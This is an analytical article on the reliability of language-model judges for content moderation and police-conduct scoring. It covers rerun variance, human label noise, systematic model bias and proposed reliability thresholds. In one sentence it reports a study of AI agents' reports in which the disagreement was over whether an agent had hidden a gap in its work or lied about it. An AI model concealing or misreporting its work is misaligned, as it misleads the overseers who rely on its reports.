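When five runs split three to two, the majority gives a verdict, but the split is also evidence that the comment is borderline. A forum could choose to act on a verdict only when all runs agree, and send the remaining comments to a person.

The example uses 1,000 comments, of which 900 are plainly civil with p = 0.01 and 100 are borderline with p = 0.7. It assumes that runs are independent and that a human reviewer would always give the same comment the same verdict. The last column shows how many comments would get a different outcome if the forum repeated the whole procedure.

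| Procedure | Model calls | Human reviews | Outcomes that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1,000 | 0 | 60 |
| Majority of three | 3,000 | 0 | 34 |
| Majority of five | 5,000 | 0 | 27 |
| Majority of eleven | 11,000 | 0 | 14 |
| Three runs, splits reviewed | 3,000 | 90 | 5 or 45 |
| Five runs, splits reviewed | 5,000 | 127 | under 1 or 28 |

The lower figures in the last two rows apply if reviewers would remove the borderline comments, as the model usually does, and the higher figures apply if reviewers would leave them up. In the second case, three runs all flag a borderline comment 34% of the time, and the forum removes it without review. In nearly all other cases, a reviewer leaves it up. Two people who post the same words then have a 45% chance of different treatment, slightly worse than with a single run. Human review makes outcomes steadier only if reviewers tend to agree with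 the model or if the forum uses enough runs that they rarely all agree by chance.

The number of reviews also depends on the easy comments. If the 900 civil ones had p = 0.05 instead of 0.01, three runs would send 191 comments to reviewers instead of 90.

Measured rates of split votes vary a lot. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 split on 69 of the 774 reports by AI agents (9%). In 43 of those 69, the disagreement was mainly over whether an agent had hidden a gap in its work or lied about it. If hiding and lying led to the same penalty, only about 26 reports would need a reviewer. In a pilot by Ayyagari, Gemini 2.5 Pro split on 10 of 50 comparisons of AI answers (20%) over ten runs, even at temperature zero.

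A decision model returns a probability, so it can flag a borderline item in a single call. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran their decision model five times on students' chemistry answers, about 3% of verdicts changed at least once. Reviewing every answer with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6 would have caught all of them.

Some operators take no action on a split vote, and don't send it to a reviewer. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a checking system for educational AI that raises an alarm only if every run finds a failure. For three of its checks, moving from one run to three cut alarms by about 40% on average. The system stops at the first pass, so an item that passes on the first run needs only one call. On a forum, if each run had a 70% chance of flagging a comment, requiring three out of three would remove it only 34% of the time. This would protect innocent commenters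 but also leave up more comments that break the rules.

Split votes can also help find the comments that people disagree about. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested this on 1,000 comments from a hate-speech collection, aiming to find the quarter on which human annotators disagreed most. GPT-5.4 Nano judged each comment under five prompts that emphasised different concerns, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression.

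Counting the five prompts' votes gave an F1 score of 0.50, hardly better than the 0.49 from rerunning one prompt ten times. Selecting every comment would score 0.40. The score rose to 0.59 when Wawer and Chudziak also measured how similar the written reasons were, but that gain disappeared with five identical prompts. The useful signal was a split vote among prompts that gave similar reasons. Votes alone would also have given the reviewers too many comments, since the five prompts split three to two on 762 of the 1,000. The reasons were similar in only 127 of those splits.

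No rule based on split votes catches an error that all the voters share. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, reports a starker case from a company that predicts which version of a web page will attract more customers. On 109 new tests, the model's votes were unanimous 33 times. An earlier run had covered 31 of those tests, and its verdicts matched every time. Yet in this small sample, agreement with the real winners was slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.10.

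### Prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* marks uncertain items by comparing the model's scores with human ratings. It replaces the single score with a set of scores that should contain the human rating with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses a simple version for scores from 1 to 5. The researcher collects n items that people have already rated, calculates the gap between the model's score and the human score for each, and sorts the gaps from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, the margin is the gap in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 items, that is the 90th smallest gap. If the margin is 1, a new score of 4 becomes the set {3, 4, 5}. A police department that reviews every stop scoring 2 or less for respect could leave that stop unreviewed, because all three scores are above 2. A score of 3 would give {2, 3, 4}, which includes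 scores on both sides of the cutoff, so a person should look at the stop.

Because the margin comes from human ratings, it widens when the model is consistently wrong, even if every rerun gives the same score. But the resulting sets of scores can be too wide to use. When Gupta and Kumar applied the method to ratings of text summaries, the sets contained on average about 3.0 of the five possible scores for relevance and 4.9 for fluency.

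This version gives every item the same margin, so two sets for the same quality differ in size only when one is cut off by the end of the scale. It can't show which of two comments that both scored 3 was harder to judge. The 90% coverage is also an average over all items and may be much lower for borderline ones.

The guarantee also requires the new items to resemble the rated ones. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) states this condition as exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new items together would make no statistical difference. A forum that changes its rule or model version breaks the condition and has to collect new human ratings.

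## How consistent human judges are, and when a steady verdict is wrong

People also give different verdicts on the same conduct. Moderators overrule one another, opposing lawyers read the same police report differently, and annotators who label a text twice often contradict themselves. Researchers usually check models against these human verdicts, so noise in them limits how accurate any model can appear.

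### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide up human inconsistency in their book *Noise*. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a paper that applies the book to cancer treatment, gives their two equations:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

*Bias* is the average error, and *system noise* is the variation among judgments that ought to be identical. *Level noise* comes from some judges being harsher than others overall. *Pattern noise* comes from judges reacting differently to particular cases. It includes *occasion noise*, in which passing causes such as tiredness can lead one judge to decide the same case differently on another day.

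Each kind of noise has a close match among the variance components for language models:

| Noise | Among moderators | Among models | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | One removes more comments than another | One flags more comments than another | Severity |
| Pattern, lasting part | Two equally strict moderators remove different comments | Two equally strict models flag different comments | Item×model |
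| Occasion | One moderator decides differently next week | A rerun gives a different verdict | Run |

The comparison between people and models is loosest for occasion noise. Someone who judges a comment twice may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent, or may have changed their mind for a good reason. A model normally starts each rerun from scratch.

The first equation also shows that a steady verdict can be wrong. Suppose a model's respect scores for each traffic stop average half a point too low and vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point. Bias and noise each add 0.25 to the mean squared error, so averaging unlimited reruns would remove only half of it. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* repeats a warning from Kahneman and his co-authors that an absence of noise does not imply an absence of error.

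In a *noise audit*, many people judge the same cases. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found enough noise in human labels to change estimates of ChatGPT's performance. But an audit can't separate occasion noise from lasting differences between judges unless the same people judge the same cases again.

### People who label the same text twice

Few researchers have asked people to judge the same item more than once. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 relevant ones that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

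They then ran their own test, in which 16 American crowdworkers labelled 50 texts as offensive or not, then relabelled them two weeks later. On average, the workers repeated their own label 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found almost the same rate for hate speech, 74.5%, over a similar interval.

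These crowdworkers look much less consistent than the models that Reiter and colleagues tested on tweets, where two runs gave different labels about 4% of the time at a typical flag rate. But earlier annotators had disagreed on the 50 texts, and models' verdicts also vary more on hard material, as they did on the contested legal appeals. Some crowdworkers may also have been careless. A fair comparison would have a model label the same 50 texts more than once.

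The crowdworkers disagreed with themselves 25.6% of the time and with one another 31.7% of the time. The first rate reflects occasion noise, and the second reflects occasion noise plus any lasting differences between people. For yes-or-no labels, each rate is twice a variance, so their ratio, 0.81, is the share of the variance that comes from occasion noise. About four fifths of the disagreement over these texts therefore came from people being inconsistent with themselves. This estimate is rough, and a more varied group would probably have shown larger lasting differences.

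### Moderators who overrule each other

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement in real moderation using five years of public logs from 24 Reddit forums, with about 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. They counted a case as disputed if two or more moderators took opposing actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions, and 46% of the actions in those cases were in ones involving a bot.

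The study describes this as one case in seven, but 13.5% is a share of actions, not cases. Every disputed case contains at least two actions, so no more than about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or 8%, could have been disputed. The figure also isn't the rate at which two moderators would disagree if they judged the same comment separately, because most comments received a single, unchecked decision. The logs contain only about 1.15 actions per comment.

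The logs stop in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of the bots' decisions came from simple keyword filters. One filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a term on a list for a banned topic. Such a filter has a flag probability of exactly 1 for that comment, so it would pass any test of rerun reliability. In disputed cases where a bot acted first, it removed the content 95% of the time, and people usually reversed its decision.

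The share of the disagreement that was between people is less clear. Alipour and colleagues report that 54% of disputed actions were in cases with no bot, but also that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human. Both figures can be true only if the human-only disputes contained, on average, more than ten times as many actions as the others.

Six language models then tried to predict the final decision in 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. Each model saw the comment, the forum's description and its rules. The sample had equal numbers of approvals and removals, so guessing would score about 0.5 on macro-F1, which averages performance on the two verdicts. The best model, Llama 70B, had these scores:

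| Type of case | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.59 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.51 |
| Undisputed, with a bot involved | 0.51 |

The model did little better than guessing when human moderators had disagreed with one another. It did almost as well on disputes involving bots as on undisputed human decisions, probably because many of the bots' mistakes were obvious from the text. Even the best score was low, but moderators often acted on something other than the comment itself, and about 40% of the log came from actions on whole threads.

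### Respect and legality in police stops

People with different experiences of the police may apply different standards to the same stop. Golazizian and colleagues had 27 Los Angeles residents rate, from 1 to 5, how respectfully officers and drivers behaved. Twenty of the residents had never worked in law enforcement or been arrested or jailed. The table shows how the ratings of two other groups differed from theirs, after adjusting for the perceived characteristics of the people in the stop.

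| Group | Raters | Officers | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previously arrested or jailed | 2 | +0.55 | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Police-affiliated | 5 | +0.53 | +0.84 |

Surprisingly, the people with a history of arrest or jail gave officers higher ratings, and the police-affiliated group gave drivers higher ratings. But the first group had only two people, who can't represent everyone who has been arrested. These two may just have been lenient, in which case their 190 ratings reflect level noise between individuals, not a difference between communities.

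In a Dallas study, community members, university staff and students, and police supervisors scored ten videos for procedural justice, which covers neutrality, trust, respect and whether people get a say (Dolly, Hansen and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings*). The groups' median scores ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, and the differences were not statistically significant. With ten videos and volunteer raters, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also excluded videos showing force, where opinions might differ most. Within groups, scores varied widely for some videos, especially one in which a person seemed to be in a mental health crisis.

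The Dallas study also tested an automated system called TrustStat, whose median score of 89.5 was close to the human ones. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had stretched TrustStat's scores to fit the range of the human scores. Any system treated this way would get scores roughly similar to the human ones, even if it ranked the videos badly.

In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi studied officers' written reasons for stopping pedestrians in a large American city. A stop is legal only if specific facts make it reasonable to suspect a crime. Attorneys for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the stops and an attorney for the city reviewed the same 1,311 reports and agreed on whether the stop was legal in 1,140 of them, or 87.0%. The lawyers rejected one report that said little more than that a man was "acting suspiciously" outside a high school.

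Chance accounts for much of that agreement. The plaintiffs' attorneys found 80.3% of stops lawful across the full sample. If the city's attorney had found about the same share lawful, the two sides would have agreed 68% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.59. The lawyers had opposing interests, which may have made them disagree more than neutral experts would.

After Abrams and Choi fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the plaintiffs' attorneys' verdicts, it matched those attorneys on 90.1% of new stops. They suggest the model may be close to the limit set by expert disagreement. It was able to exceed 87.0% partly because it had learned one side's standard, which the city's attorney had no reason to share. GPT-5.2, which had only written instructions, matched the attorneys on 81.5%, barely more than a program that called every stop lawful.

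The fine-tuned model's confidence helped identify stops that divided the lawyers. The two sides agreed on 65.4% of the stops in the eighth where the model was least confident and 95.6% in the eighth where it was most confident. Human reviewers could use the model's confidence to find contested stops, including ones on which it would give the same verdict every time.

### When disagreement reflects different standards

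Calling all this disagreement "noise" assumes that the judges should have agreed. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), on rating toxic comments, lists four sources of disagreement: differences between the raters, problems with the comment, unclear instructions and true randomness. Only the randomness is noise in the strict sense. If former police officers and people who have been arrested expect different things of an officer, their ratings may differ because each group is applying its own standard correctly.

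A model's steady verdict can hide this difference. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 could give the same answer on every run and still represent only the plaintiffs' reading of the law. Averaging over groups doesn't solve the problem, because the average mostly reflects whichever group supplied the most ratings, which in the Los Angeles data was the 20 residents in neither of the other groups.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues proposed using repeat labelling to distinguish different standards from uncertainty. They suggested that if people label a text the same way twice but disagree with one another, they probably hold different views, and if they also change their own labels, the text is probably ambiguous. Their test didn't support the idea. Two researchers tried to sort the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they agreed poorly on the offensive-language texts (a kappa of 0.26).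 The final categories did not explain how consistently the crowdworkers had labelled the texts.

Differences between judges' standards don't justify deciding a person's case at random. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that even where people legitimately disagree, each can be expected to be self-consistent. A strict moderator would remove a borderline insult and a tolerant one would leave it up, and both could defend their decision. A model that removes it in six runs out of ten applies neither standard, and the person who wrote the insult could not have predicted the outcome from the rule.

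A 60% chance that the model flags the insult doesn't necessarily mean that 60% of people would flag it, so leaving removal to chance may not give each view in a community its due weight. Wawer and Chudziak found that rerunning one prompt identified the hate-speech comments that divided people only slightly better than selecting every comment did. A forum that wants to give several views weight can ask people who hold them, write the result into its rule, and apply that rule the same way to everyone.

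### How reliability caps agreement

Noise in human labels also makes it harder to tell how accurate a model is. A standard formula from test theory, which goes back to Charles Spearman, gives the highest correlation that two noisy measures can have. If their errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. The true correlation can't exceed 1, so the observed one can't exceed √(ρ₁ρ₂).

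*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 among people who labeled posts as hateful, offensive or neutral. The first column of the table uses this figure as the reliability of one person's labels. The second uses the reliability of three such people's averaged labels, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula. The third uses a set of unusually consistent human ratings.

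| Reliability of the model | One person (0.50) | Average of three (0.75) | Very consistent ratings (0.996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.998 |

Once a model's reliability is 0.93, making the model perfectly steady raises the cap against one person's labels only from 0.68 to 0.71. Adding labels from two more people instead raises the cap from 0.68 to 0.84. An operator who wants to know whether a model is accurate may therefore learn more by paying for more human labels than for more runs.

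The cap only limits how high a correlation can be, so a low correlation doesn't show that noise is to blame. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* found that two different models agreed with each other (alpha of 0.80) much more than models agreed with crowdworkers. The paper suggests that noisy crowd labels may be the reason. That is possible given the cap, but two models with the same misconception about empathy would produce the same result.

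In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, not human conduct, and the average of their ratings had a reliability of 0.996. When average ratings are this reliable, human noise can explain almost none of any large disagreement with a model judge, including the two in this study.

### Claude Haiku and the word "you"

A model can repeat its verdicts reliably while making a systematic error, as Yue and Vance show in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (October 2026). They compared language models with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. By that standard, 7.6% of the comments were toxic, but Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%.

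Haiku agreed with itself far more than with the crowd. When it relabelled a sample of about 60,000 comments, only 2.4% of its flags changed, and kappa between the two runs was 0.93. The error rates in the study imply a kappa of about 0.24 between the same flags and the crowd's. When Haiku instead rated each comment from 0 to 100, and Yue and Vance flagged only as many comments as the crowd had, kappa with the crowd was 0.31.

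By the cap formula, noise alone could explain that 0.31 only if the crowd labels had a reliability of about 0.1, assuming the ratings were as steady as the flags. This seems too low for labels that mostly combine four votes. Yue and Vance also found that Haiku tended to wrongly treat a comment as toxic because it addressed somebody directly.

| Comments the crowd called non-toxic | Flagged by Haiku | Flagged by one crowd rater |
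|---|---|---|
| No "you" or similar word | 12% | 6% |
| Four or more such words | 51% | 10% |

Comments that say "you" a lot might also be ruder in other ways, so Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among replies deep in a thread that the crowd considered clearly harmless, replacing "you" with "they" reduced the share flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the share flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

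The pattern was just as strong among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive. Haiku flagged 8.3% of those with no "you" and 42.9% of those with four or more. This makes it less likely that Haiku was detecting subtle rudeness the crowd had missed.

On a forum, this error would mainly affect people who reply to one another. It can also reverse a research finding, because "you" appears more often in replies deeper in a thread. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Rerunning Haiku on the sample changed its slope by only 0.02 points, so a researcher who repeated the analysis would have found the same false trend. Replacing "you" throughout the sample removed about two thirds of the distortion.

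Comparing models would not have exposed the error either, because all seven in the study shared it, and an error that every judge shares doesn't show up as level or pattern noise. Each model flagged harmless comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none, even when it flagged no more comments overall than the crowd did. Giving the models more context didn't fix the error, and Haiku's false trend among replies grew when it could also see the comment being answered.

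Choosing the model that agreed best with people would also have led to the wrong conclusion. Haiku's 0–100 ratings agreed with the crowd's labels better than Gemma's verdicts did (kappa 0.31 versus 0.26), but toxicity rose with depth in Haiku's ratings and fell in both Gemma's verdicts and the crowd's labels. Yue and Vance propose collecting human labels for a carefully chosen sample and using them to correct the model's estimate of the trend. In simulated audits, a thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's result.

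## What reliability moderation and oversight should require

Claude Haiku's flags on news comments hardly changed between runs and yet were often wrong, so a reliability figure can rule out using a model to punish people but can't justify it. Ruling a model out requires a minimum figure, and most researchers take theirs from a short list of familiar numbers that other people chose for other purposes.

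### Where the familiar numbers come from

The best-known reliability threshold is 0.80. It comes from a 1980 remark by Krippendorff about content analysis, in which trained coders sort newspaper articles and other texts into categories. When the coders' reliability fell below about 0.8, correlations between the things they had coded tended not to be statistically significant. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a text-coding program, summarises Krippendorff's later advice that researchers can rely on most data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and should reject anything below 0.667. The manual adds that they should be stricter if the result could affect or endanger somebody's life, but gives no figure.

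Landis and Koch (1977) introduced verbal labels for kappa in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* to describe how well two neurologists agreed about which patients had multiple sclerosis. They called a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but acknowledged that the divisions were "clearly arbitrary". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* labels the same two ranges "good" and "very good", and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used.

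The strictest reliability standards come from psychological testing. Researchers often cite a 1978 textbook by Jum Nunnally for the rule that a reliability of 0.70 is enough. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) reports that Nunnally recommended 0.70 only for the early stages of research, and 0.80 for most basic research. For important decisions that depend on one person's exact score, he set a minimum of 0.90 and a desirable standard of 0.95. Of 40 then-recent articles that cited the book for 0.70, only four were about early research or the development of a new scale.

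The table applies these numbers to a forum where a model flags 5% of comments. The last column is the re-flag failure rate, calculated from kappa and the flag rate.

| Coefficient | Original purpose | Flags that would not repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61, "substantial" | Discussing one medical example | 37% |
| 0.667 | Lowest acceptable figure in content analysis | 32% |
| 0.80 | Usual standard in content analysis | 19% |
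| 0.90 | Minimum for decisions about individual test-takers | 9.5% |
| 0.95 | Desirable standard for those decisions | 4.8% |

A researcher could describe a model as having "almost perfect" agreement with itself even if a rerun would clear nearly one in five of the people it flagged.

David Williamson and colleagues proposed criteria for automated exam scoring in 2012. As Kishore lists them, the machine's scores should correlate with human scores at 0.70 or more and reach a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70. Agreement between machine and human should be no more than 0.10 below agreement between humans, and the average machine and human scores should differ by at most 0.15 standard deviations.

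All four criteria compare the machine with people, and none requires running it twice. By the cap formula, a model that measured exactly what human raters measure could pass the correlation test with a reliability of only 0.57 if the raters' average had a reliability of 0.87, as in Kishore's simulation. Kishore's simulated panel of models met all the criteria even though it gave higher scores for length.

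Nobody set these figures for deciding sanctions. In content analysis, coding errors are spread over a whole collection of texts and usually only weaken a finding. Nunnally's figure for decisions about individuals comes closest, since those decisions include college admission and professional licensing. But a forum may judge someone on a single comment, which provides less evidence than a test with many questions.

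Moderation mistakes also harm different people, either the author of a wrongly removed comment or the target of an insult left in place. *Reliability of test scores and decisions* sorts methods for pass-or-fail tests by their *loss function*, the rule for how much each mistake counts. Under a threshold rule, every wrong decision counts the same, whereas a quadratic rule counts large errors far more heavily than small ones. Removal is closer to a threshold, because a comment just under the cut disappears as completely as a harmless one. An operator who adopts 0.80 without considering the harm from each kind of mistake is accepting someone else's judgment of how much those mistakes matter.

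### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since 17 February 2024. Platforms other than small companies must publish reports on their moderation. If they use automated tools, Article 15 requires the reports to include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. It sets no threshold for either and doesn't require platforms to test whether a tool gives the same verdict each time it judges the same content. Platforms that must offer an internal complaints system may not decide complaints by automated means alone.

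Accuracy can be a poor measure of how well a moderation tool works. On a forum where 5% of comments break the rules, a tool that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate and perfectly repeatable.

The EU AI Act classes some of the uses with more serious consequences as high-risk. These include systems that employers use to evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and some police tools, such as those for judging how reliable evidence is. A system that scored officers' respect for drivers would probably count as an employment use. Ordinary content moderation is not on the high-risk list.

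Article 15 of that Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life, but the Act gives no figure for accuracy or reliability. The system's maker must declare its accuracy levels in the instructions. The system should also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which could plausibly include different verdicts on the same recording.

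As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to employment and law-enforcement uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an employer or police force should check the date in the text now in force. Neither law specifies how reliable a model has to be, so operators have to work that out from the consequences.

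### The standard error near a cut

*Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2015) disputes the common advice that a test measures individuals precisely once its reliability passes 0.80 or 0.90. Reliability describes a group of scores, so the relevant figure for one person is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a score and the average that person would get over many repetitions.

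The dependability coefficient, Φ, converts easily into a standard error. Let one point on the scale equal the standard deviation of the real differences between items, so that the item variance is 1. Then

Φ = 1 / (1 + σ²(Δ)), so the standard error is √(1/Φ − 1)

A Φ of 0.80 gives a standard error of √0.25, or half a point. Suppose a comment's universe score, its average over all acceptable wordings, models and runs, is half a point, or one standard error, below the cutoff for removal. If the errors are normally distributed, the comment will score above the cutoff 16% of the time. At a Φ of 0.95, the standard error is 0.23, which puts the comment 2.2 standard errors below the cutoff and lowers the chance to 1.5%.

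| Φ | Standard error | Flagged if ¼ point below the cut | ½ point below | 1 point below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.71 | 36% | 24% | 7.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 23% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 14% | 1.5% | under 0.01% |

The table is based on two assumptions, that errors follow a bell curve and that their spread is the same for every comment. Real scores bunch at whole numbers, and scores for ambiguous comments tend to vary more than scores for clear ones. Ambiguous comments are often close to the cutoff, so the true risks there may be higher than the table shows.

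Raising Φ from 0.80 to 0.95 helps a great deal with comments half a point from the cut, and much less with those a quarter of a point away. Even a very reliable model can't settle the closest cases, so the operator also needs a rule for them. The operator could remove a comment automatically only if its score is more than 1.645 standard errors above the cut, and send comments that score between the cut and that threshold to a person. A comment whose universe score is exactly at the cut then has a 5% chance of automatic removal, and one below the cut has a lower chance.

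The next table applies that rule to 10,000 comments, of which 500 have universe scores above the cut. It assumes that universe scores also follow a bell curve. "Wrong" means the comment's universe score is below the cut.

| Φ | Scores above the cut | Of these, wrong | Removed automatically with the margin | Of these, wrong | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 706 | 333 | 137 | 15 | 569 |
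| 0.90 | 593 | 192 | 187 | 9 | 406 |
| 0.95 | 544 | 119 | 244 | 6 | 300 |

Without a margin, nearly half the comments removed by a model with a Φ of 0.80 should have stayed up by the model's own average standard. Comments just below the cutoff greatly outnumber those far above it, so even a small chance of error on each leads to many wrongful removals. The margin reduces wrongful removals from 333 to 15 but requires 569 human reviews. Better reliability mostly saves human work, because the operator can use a narrower margin.

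A real forum won't match these counts, because most comments are plainly civil and the scores don't form a bell curve. An operator can make the same kind of table from its own comments.

### Minimums for four uses

The figures in the next table are proposals based on these calculations. No standards body has adopted them, and an operator with different costs could justify different figures.

| Use | Statistic | What the test should vary | Proposed minimum | Borderline items |
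|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a trend | Standard error of the change | Wording, model, run | Change at least twice its standard error, and in the same direction under every condition | No separate decision |
| Ordering a review queue | Eρ² | Wording, run | 0.80, or 0.70 if reviewers read the whole queue | Random checks lower down |
| Reversible automatic removal | Φ, or re-flag failure rate for yes-or-no verdicts | Wording, run | Φ of 0.90, or at most 10% failure | A person decides before removal |
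| Discipline or legal consequences | Φ and the standard error of the person's score | Wording, model, run and, for general conduct, incident | 0.95 | A person decides every case |

A researcher who tracks civility over time doesn't need reliable verdicts on single comments. If the forum has 10,000 comments a month and the model flags about 5% of them, the standard error of the difference between two months is about 0.31 percentage points. A steady bias towards harshness largely cancels out when months are compared, if the rule, prompt and model version stay the same.

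Averaging doesn't remove a bias from a trend if the bias grows with the variable being studied, as with the models' reaction to the word "you" in deeper replies. The researcher should also check the trend's direction against human labels, and report a range if acceptable wordings produce different sizes of change.

A model that only decides what reviewers read first is ranking comments, so the generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is the right statistic. If reviewers finish the queue every day, a bad score can only delay a review, so a coefficient of 0.70 is probably enough.

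Many reviewers don't have time to read the whole ranked list. Suppose they read only the top 10%, and the forum most wants them to see the worst 5%. If scores are normally distributed, they would see about 76% of those worst comments at an Eρ² of 0.70, 85% at 0.80 and 94% at 0.90. At the proposed 0.80, they would miss about one in seven. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the remaining comments so that the forum can estimate how many serious ones it misses and every comment has some chance of review.

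Automatic removal needs the dependability coefficient (Φ), because severity affects which comments cross the cut. The proposed Φ of 0.90 applies together with the safety margin. In the example, if the forum rejudged its automatically removed comments with new wordings and new runs, about 11% would score below the cut and be cleared outright. The figure is 19% at a Φ of 0.80 and 6% at 0.95.

A judge that answers only yes or no gives no score for measuring a margin. The operator can instead run flagged cases a second time with a different acceptable wording of the prompt, require that no more than 10% lose their flag, and send cases to a reviewer when the runs disagree. Because the forum has chosen one model, the test can treat the model as fixed until its version changes.

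The 10% is tolerable only if removal is reversible in practice. The commenter should get a prompt notice, and a person should be able to restore the comment while the discussion is still going on. A removal that counts towards a ban has a lasting effect, so it shouldn't count until a person has confirmed it.

Disciplinary decisions require the higher standard because an employee can lose wages or a job before anyone finds the error, and the harm may be impossible to undo. Another capable model should also reach the same conclusion.

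If the department wants to judge an officer's usual behaviour, differences between incidents are a source of error too. If one traffic stop measured that behaviour with a reliability of 0.30, similar to the figure for a single email in the student-writing study by Song and colleagues, the department would need 45 stops to reach 0.95 by the Spearman–Brown formula. It would need more if some officers work in places with more hostile drivers, and extra stops would not correct a consistent bias in the model towards a particular officer. A complaint about one stop concerns only what happened on that recording.

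In either case the model's verdict should not be the finding. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, reports on a November 2025 workshop about language models in British policing. The workshop dealt with transcripts and summaries, not verdicts on conduct, but one of its conclusions bears directly on such verdicts. It concluded that models used in policing should describe facts, such as when a suspect entered a room, and leave out moral judgments, such as that the suspect walked in "suspiciously". A department could follow this by having the model mark the moments when somebody raised their voice or an officer gave no reason for a search. A supervisor would then watch those moments and decide whether the officer was disrespectful.

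The workshop also explains that adding a person isn't a complete remedy, because people tend to accept an answer because it is automated, particularly when they are busy or inexperienced. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend checking whether officers actually make the final decision, and warn that time savings may mean officers are accepting answers uncritically. For borderline comments, the simplest precaution is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the model's verdict.

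Kishore's simulated scores suggest how many calls the minimums might require. For a queue, one call per item is enough, with an Eρ² of 0.84 for a fixed model. For automatic removal with the same fixed model, averaging three calls with three different wordings raises Φ from 0.81 to 0.93. For discipline, where the model counts as a source of error, reaching 0.95 takes about 36 calls, with four wordings on each of nine models. Real variance components will differ, but it is sensible for discipline to need the most calls per item, because an employer should have few disciplinary cases, while a forum may have millions of comments to check.

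### Arbitrary numbers, inconsistent people and easy comments

A fixed minimum of 0.90 is defensible, even though a judge at 0.89 is hardly worse, because an operator can trace it back to a tolerated harm and change it if the tolerance seems wrong. For example, an operator who thinks a 5% chance of automatic removal is too high for a comment exactly at the cutoff can choose 2%, which widens the margin from 1.645 to 2.05 standard errors and sends more comments to reviewers.

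It also helps to choose the minimum acceptable reliability before seeing the result. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people used a four-point scale to rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances. Alpha was 0.76. The chance that the true value was below 0.70 was only about 1%, but the chance that it was below 0.80 was 95%. An analyst who chose the minimum afterwards could therefore make the same data pass or fail. Treating the four ratings as unordered categories would have lowered alpha to 0.48, so the analyst needs to choose the measure in advance too.

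The inconsistency of human judges is a harder problem for these proposals. Crowdworkers who labelled contested texts twice gave the same answer only 74% of the time, and opposing lawyers reading reports of police stops agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.59. A forum that rejects a model for scoring 0.85 but keeps moderators who would score 0.60 leaves its users worse off.

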